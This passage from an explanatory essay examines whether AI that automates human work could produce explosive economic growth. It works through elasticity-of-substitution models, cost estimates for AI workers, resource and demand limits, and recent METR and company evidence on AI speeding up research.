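The formula can be checked roughly against the past. On Jones and Tonetti's measure, f fell from 0.67 in 1950 to 0.19 in 2023. At σ_task = 0.3, that should have raised the ceiling on output per worker about sixfold, or 2.5 per cent a year. They separately estimate that labour's efficiency grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Their accounting uses the same model, so the match is not independent proof, but it shows that automating most tasks over 73 years can produce ordinary growth. For the ceiling to rise by 30 per cent a year, automation would have to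 take over about 17 per cent of the tasks people still do each year, ten times the historical rate.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can bring about such a jump. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap in forecasts to the weight economists put on weak links. Bayesian Investor mostly disputes the pace of automation, noting that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever supposedly safe tasks growth depends on, which would make growth of at least 30 per cent possible by 2040. Much of that forecast depends on robots, since many of the remaining tasks are physical.

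A boom from partial automation would also be temporary. Once f stopped falling and output neared its ceiling, growth would drop to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 per cent a year.

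## Would AI that can do all human work escape the limit?

A boom from partial automation fades because people remain the scarce input. Suppose instead that AI, with robots for physical work, could do everything a worker does. Output would then be

Y = F(K, L + N)

F is the CES formula with σ still below one, K is equipment and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and N is the number of AI workers, each able to do one person's work. The number of people stays fixed, but firms can use output to build more AI workers, so investment can now increase labour as well as capital.

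A low elasticity limits growth only when one input grows faster than the other. The formula has constant returns to scale, so ten times as much of both inputs produces ten times as much output, whatever the value of σ. In the example economy with σ = 0.5, ten times the capital alone raised output by only 43 per cent. If firms also add nine AI workers for every person, labour increases tenfold too, and so does output.

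### Why the measured elasticity would rise

AI workers would consist of chips, software and robots, so statisticians would count them as capital. Suppose each AI worker costs as much to build as the equipment one person uses in the example economy, and owners divide their capital between equipment and AI workers to maximise output. If total capital rises to 10 units while the number of people stays the same, output reaches 5.7, compared with 1.43 without AI workers. With 100 units, output reaches 52, compared with 1.49 without them.

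No firm would pay a person more than an equivalent AI worker costs. Once AI workers were in use, capital per person could therefore rise a hundredfold while wages stayed the same relative to the cost of capital. An economist would infer from those figures that σ had become infinite, even though the elasticity between equipment and work, whether done by people or AI, was still 0.5. The historical estimates could therefore be correct but a poor guide to such an economy. If AI could do only part of most jobs, the measured elasticity would rise by less.

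### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers must be for output to grow by 30 per cent a year without any improvement in technology. In their model, the economy saves a constant fraction s of its output and invests it in AI workers and ordinary capital. They use a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour earns 70 per cent of income, with figures for the United States. Growth reaches 30 per cent if an AI worker costs no more than

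$150,000 × s^(10/7)

An economy that saves 20 per cent of its output, in line with Western experience, could pay about $15,000 per worker. They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the 2023 price of the H100, then the leading AI chip, and a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain.

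In this model, halving the cost of an AI worker raises growth by about 60 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for other costs, with a saving rate of 20 per cent.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, 2023 prices | $15,000 | 30% |
| Hardware prices halve every 2.5 years until late 2026 | $6,500 | 54% |
| Chip and three years of electricity, paid at the start | $37,500 | 16% |
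| Central estimate plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| The brain needs ten times as much computation | $150,000 | 6% |

The second row extends a trend from before 2023 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. They leave out the effect of demand on prices, and a rush to build AI workers could make chips more expensive. The third row corrects what looks like a mistake. By their figures, one H100 does the work of 1.6 brains and costs $60,000 with three years of electricity, or $37,500 per worker, so $15,000 is closer to a yearly cost than a purchase price. However, about half of the $37,500 is electricity, and counting only the chip would give growth of about 26 per cent. The fourth row uses their rough price for an industrial welding robot. They expect robots to get cheaper, but don't estimate by how much.

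The model also ignores depreciation. If everything lost 30 per cent of its value each year, an economy saving 20 per cent of its income would only replace what it lost, and it would have to save 40 per cent to grow by 30 per cent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. The number of AI workers would not start out large either. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million of them.

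So 30 per cent growth is possible at plausible prices, but not if one very uncertain number is off by a factor of ten. However, the model holds technology constant. If AI workers also did research, technology would improve as their numbers grew, and growth could accelerate instead of settling at a steady rate.

### Do AI workers have to be perfect substitutes?

The expression L + N treats an AI worker as a perfect replacement for a person. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue for the weaker condition that capital and labour will be gross substitutes. They accept that the two have been gross complements in the past, but think advanced AI and robotics will change this. They define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would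 not need them. Capital could then accumulate without running short of labour, and its share of income would approach 100 per cent.

In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, January 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push σ above one, but he thinks the labour share would reach zero only if σ were infinite or capital grew without bound. If σ were infinite, he writes, labour would become worthless however much capital existed. That is a mistake, because with perfect substitutes a person still earns what an equivalent AI worker costs, so labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

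His second condition is more important for growth. Investors keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Albrecht puts depreciation for advanced AI hardware at about 30 per cent a year, mostly because each new generation makes the last one obsolete, and the compensation for waiting at 3 per cent. For accumulation to continue indefinitely, capital would have to keep earning more than 33 per cent a year. If land or anything else caused returns to fall below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 per cent.

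A σ above one doesn't guarantee such returns. In the example economy with σ = 2, returns fall towards 11 per cent a year as capital grows.

However, obsolescence differs from wear because an obsolete chip still does as much work as before. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, an existing chip loses about 24 per cent of its value annually because newer ones are cheaper, which would account for most of the 30 per cent. But the same money also buys about a third more computing each year. An investor does need a return of 33 per cent on the price of a chip, but that price keeps falling. Albrecht recognises that fast progress also raises the return on capital, but his 33 per cent hurdle includes only the cost of that progress.

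Explosive growth also requires much less than he asks for. If capital and output grew a hundredfold and then stopped, the economy could still have grown by 30 per cent a year for 17 years. Trammell added in January that a succession of new goods might slow the acceleration that standard theory predicts, though he doubts the slowdown would be permanent.

### Wages and output close to full automation

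*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to perform all tasks that people can. In the model, tasks differ in how much computation they require, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Tasks are gross complements, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

At first, automation raises wages, because it puts plentiful capital to better use and lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. Once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of all inputs, too few tasks are left for the people available, and some have to compete directly with machines. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent, whatever the value of σ_task. In one of the paper's examples, with σ_task at 0.2, total wages drop by about 85 per cent as automation rises from 83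 per cent of tasks to the threshold.

Beyond the threshold, another unit of capital is worth as much as another worker, and output is proportional to the sum of capital and labour. The shortage of labour can therefore end before machines do everything, but if some tasks always need people, it eventually returns. In a simulation with a sudden burst of automation, wages collapse, but by about the ninth year firms have accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

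In the baseline simulation, machines take over all tasks within twenty years. Wages rise slightly, collapse before automation is complete, and then stay flat. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage begins at about 1.4 units and ends at 0.5. The final wage depends on the assumption that one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. If an AI worker took more capital to build, wages would settle higher.

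Output in this simulation ends up growing at 18 per cent a year, well short of explosive. That rate comes from assuming that capital produces half its own value each year and that 10 per cent of it depreciates. With depreciation of 30 per cent, the rate falls to 8 per cent. Even with full automation, growth may stay below 30 per cent a year unless technology keeps improving. Korinek and Suh show that automating research as well can make growth accelerate without limit, though for that result they assume an elasticity of one between tasks.

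### Limits other than labour

Once labour is plentiful, other inputs can become scarce. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive around 5 per cent of world income. If that share stayed constant, resources would slow growth only slightly, since ten times as much of everything else would raise output almost ninefold. But a constant share implies an elasticity of one, and low estimates of σ cast doubt on that assumption for labour. If the elasticity between resources and everything else were 0.5, output could rise at most twentyfold, enough for about 11 years of growth at 30 per cent. At 0.3, it could rise less than fourfold. Technology that uses resources more efficiently could loosen these limits.

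Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output has room to grow about a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, which would permit explosive growth if full automation took twenty years or less. They point out that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Their land figures allow a 67-fold increase, which growth of 30 per cent a year would use up in 16 years, and much of that land is farmland or forest. Their numbers show that the ultimate limits are distant, but not how fast anyone could build the mines, power stations and factories.

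China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. AI could help with construction, but only if it can do the physical work. If electricians and chip-plant technicians are still needed, the supply of AI workers depends on human labour, and investment cannot expand that supply at a constant price.

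Aghion and colleagues suggest that natural laws may limit growth even when machines do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that physics would allow enough computation on Earth for 10^17 simulated workers, more than ten million times the present population. Their estimate rules out physical limits on computing as a constraint this century, but it does not show that crops will grow faster or experiments take less time.

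People may also want other people to provide certain services. Chess programs are far stronger than the best players, yet audiences still pay to watch humans. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such services as tasks that machines can never take over and apply the partial-automation formula. If these services make up 5 to 10 per cent of the economy and the elasticity in demand is 0.7, output can still rise by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. At 25 per cent and an elasticity of one third, output rises eightfold if displaced workers move into these services, and only twofold if they don't. An eightfold rise is explosive only if it happens within about eight years. None of these values comes from data on what people would buy in such an economy, so the calculation shows how strong the preference would have to be to prevent explosive growth but doesn't estimate its actual strength. Laws that required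 a human judge or doctor would limit growth in the same way.

Explosive growth would also require people to want far more than they buy now. When a population doubles, output can double without each person consuming more, but AI workers don't consume. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would increase output enormously without any new inventions. That is true of houses and travel, but less clear for goods that the rich value because they are scarce.

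Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of these objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Given AI that can do most or all tasks, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" and regard a probability below 20 per cent as unreasonably low. In 2021 Davidson put the probability at 30 per cent, on a similar condition. Both estimates are judgements rather than results of a model. The objections are also not independent, because several of them become stronger if the elasticity between tasks is lower than Erdil and Besiroglu think.

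### How much human work AI can do now

The clearest progress is in software. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months.

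A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace someone for 27 hours, because a person who failed half their assignments would not keep most jobs. Results are also weaker where quality is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement of this kind may be a weak link in research.

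In October 2026 Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the laboratory had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This is what we would expect if writing code and directing it are complementary tasks, since automating the writing would not remove the need for people to direct it.

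A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, because a laboratory can release models more often without its capabilities improving any faster. Where they conflict, the October report deserves more weight because only it is based on a measured index of capabilities.

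Anthropic, another leading AI company, seems to have gained more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed more than half of the most informative evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR notes that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

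A doubling of research speed at one company would be a large effect, and it suggests that DeepMind's result may not hold everywhere. But it comes from a field where most work is done on computers and much of it is easy to check, so it is weak evidence about nursing or construction, where AI would also need capable and affordable robots.

None of these studies measures an elasticity of substitution. Jerbashian's estimates for software and other intangible capital come closer, but his data end in 2020, before AI could do much of this work. A direct estimate would require tracking how many people firms employ as AI gets cheaper, and separating the effect of falling prices from the effect of rapidly improving models. Estimates of σ have had the same identification problem since the 1960s.
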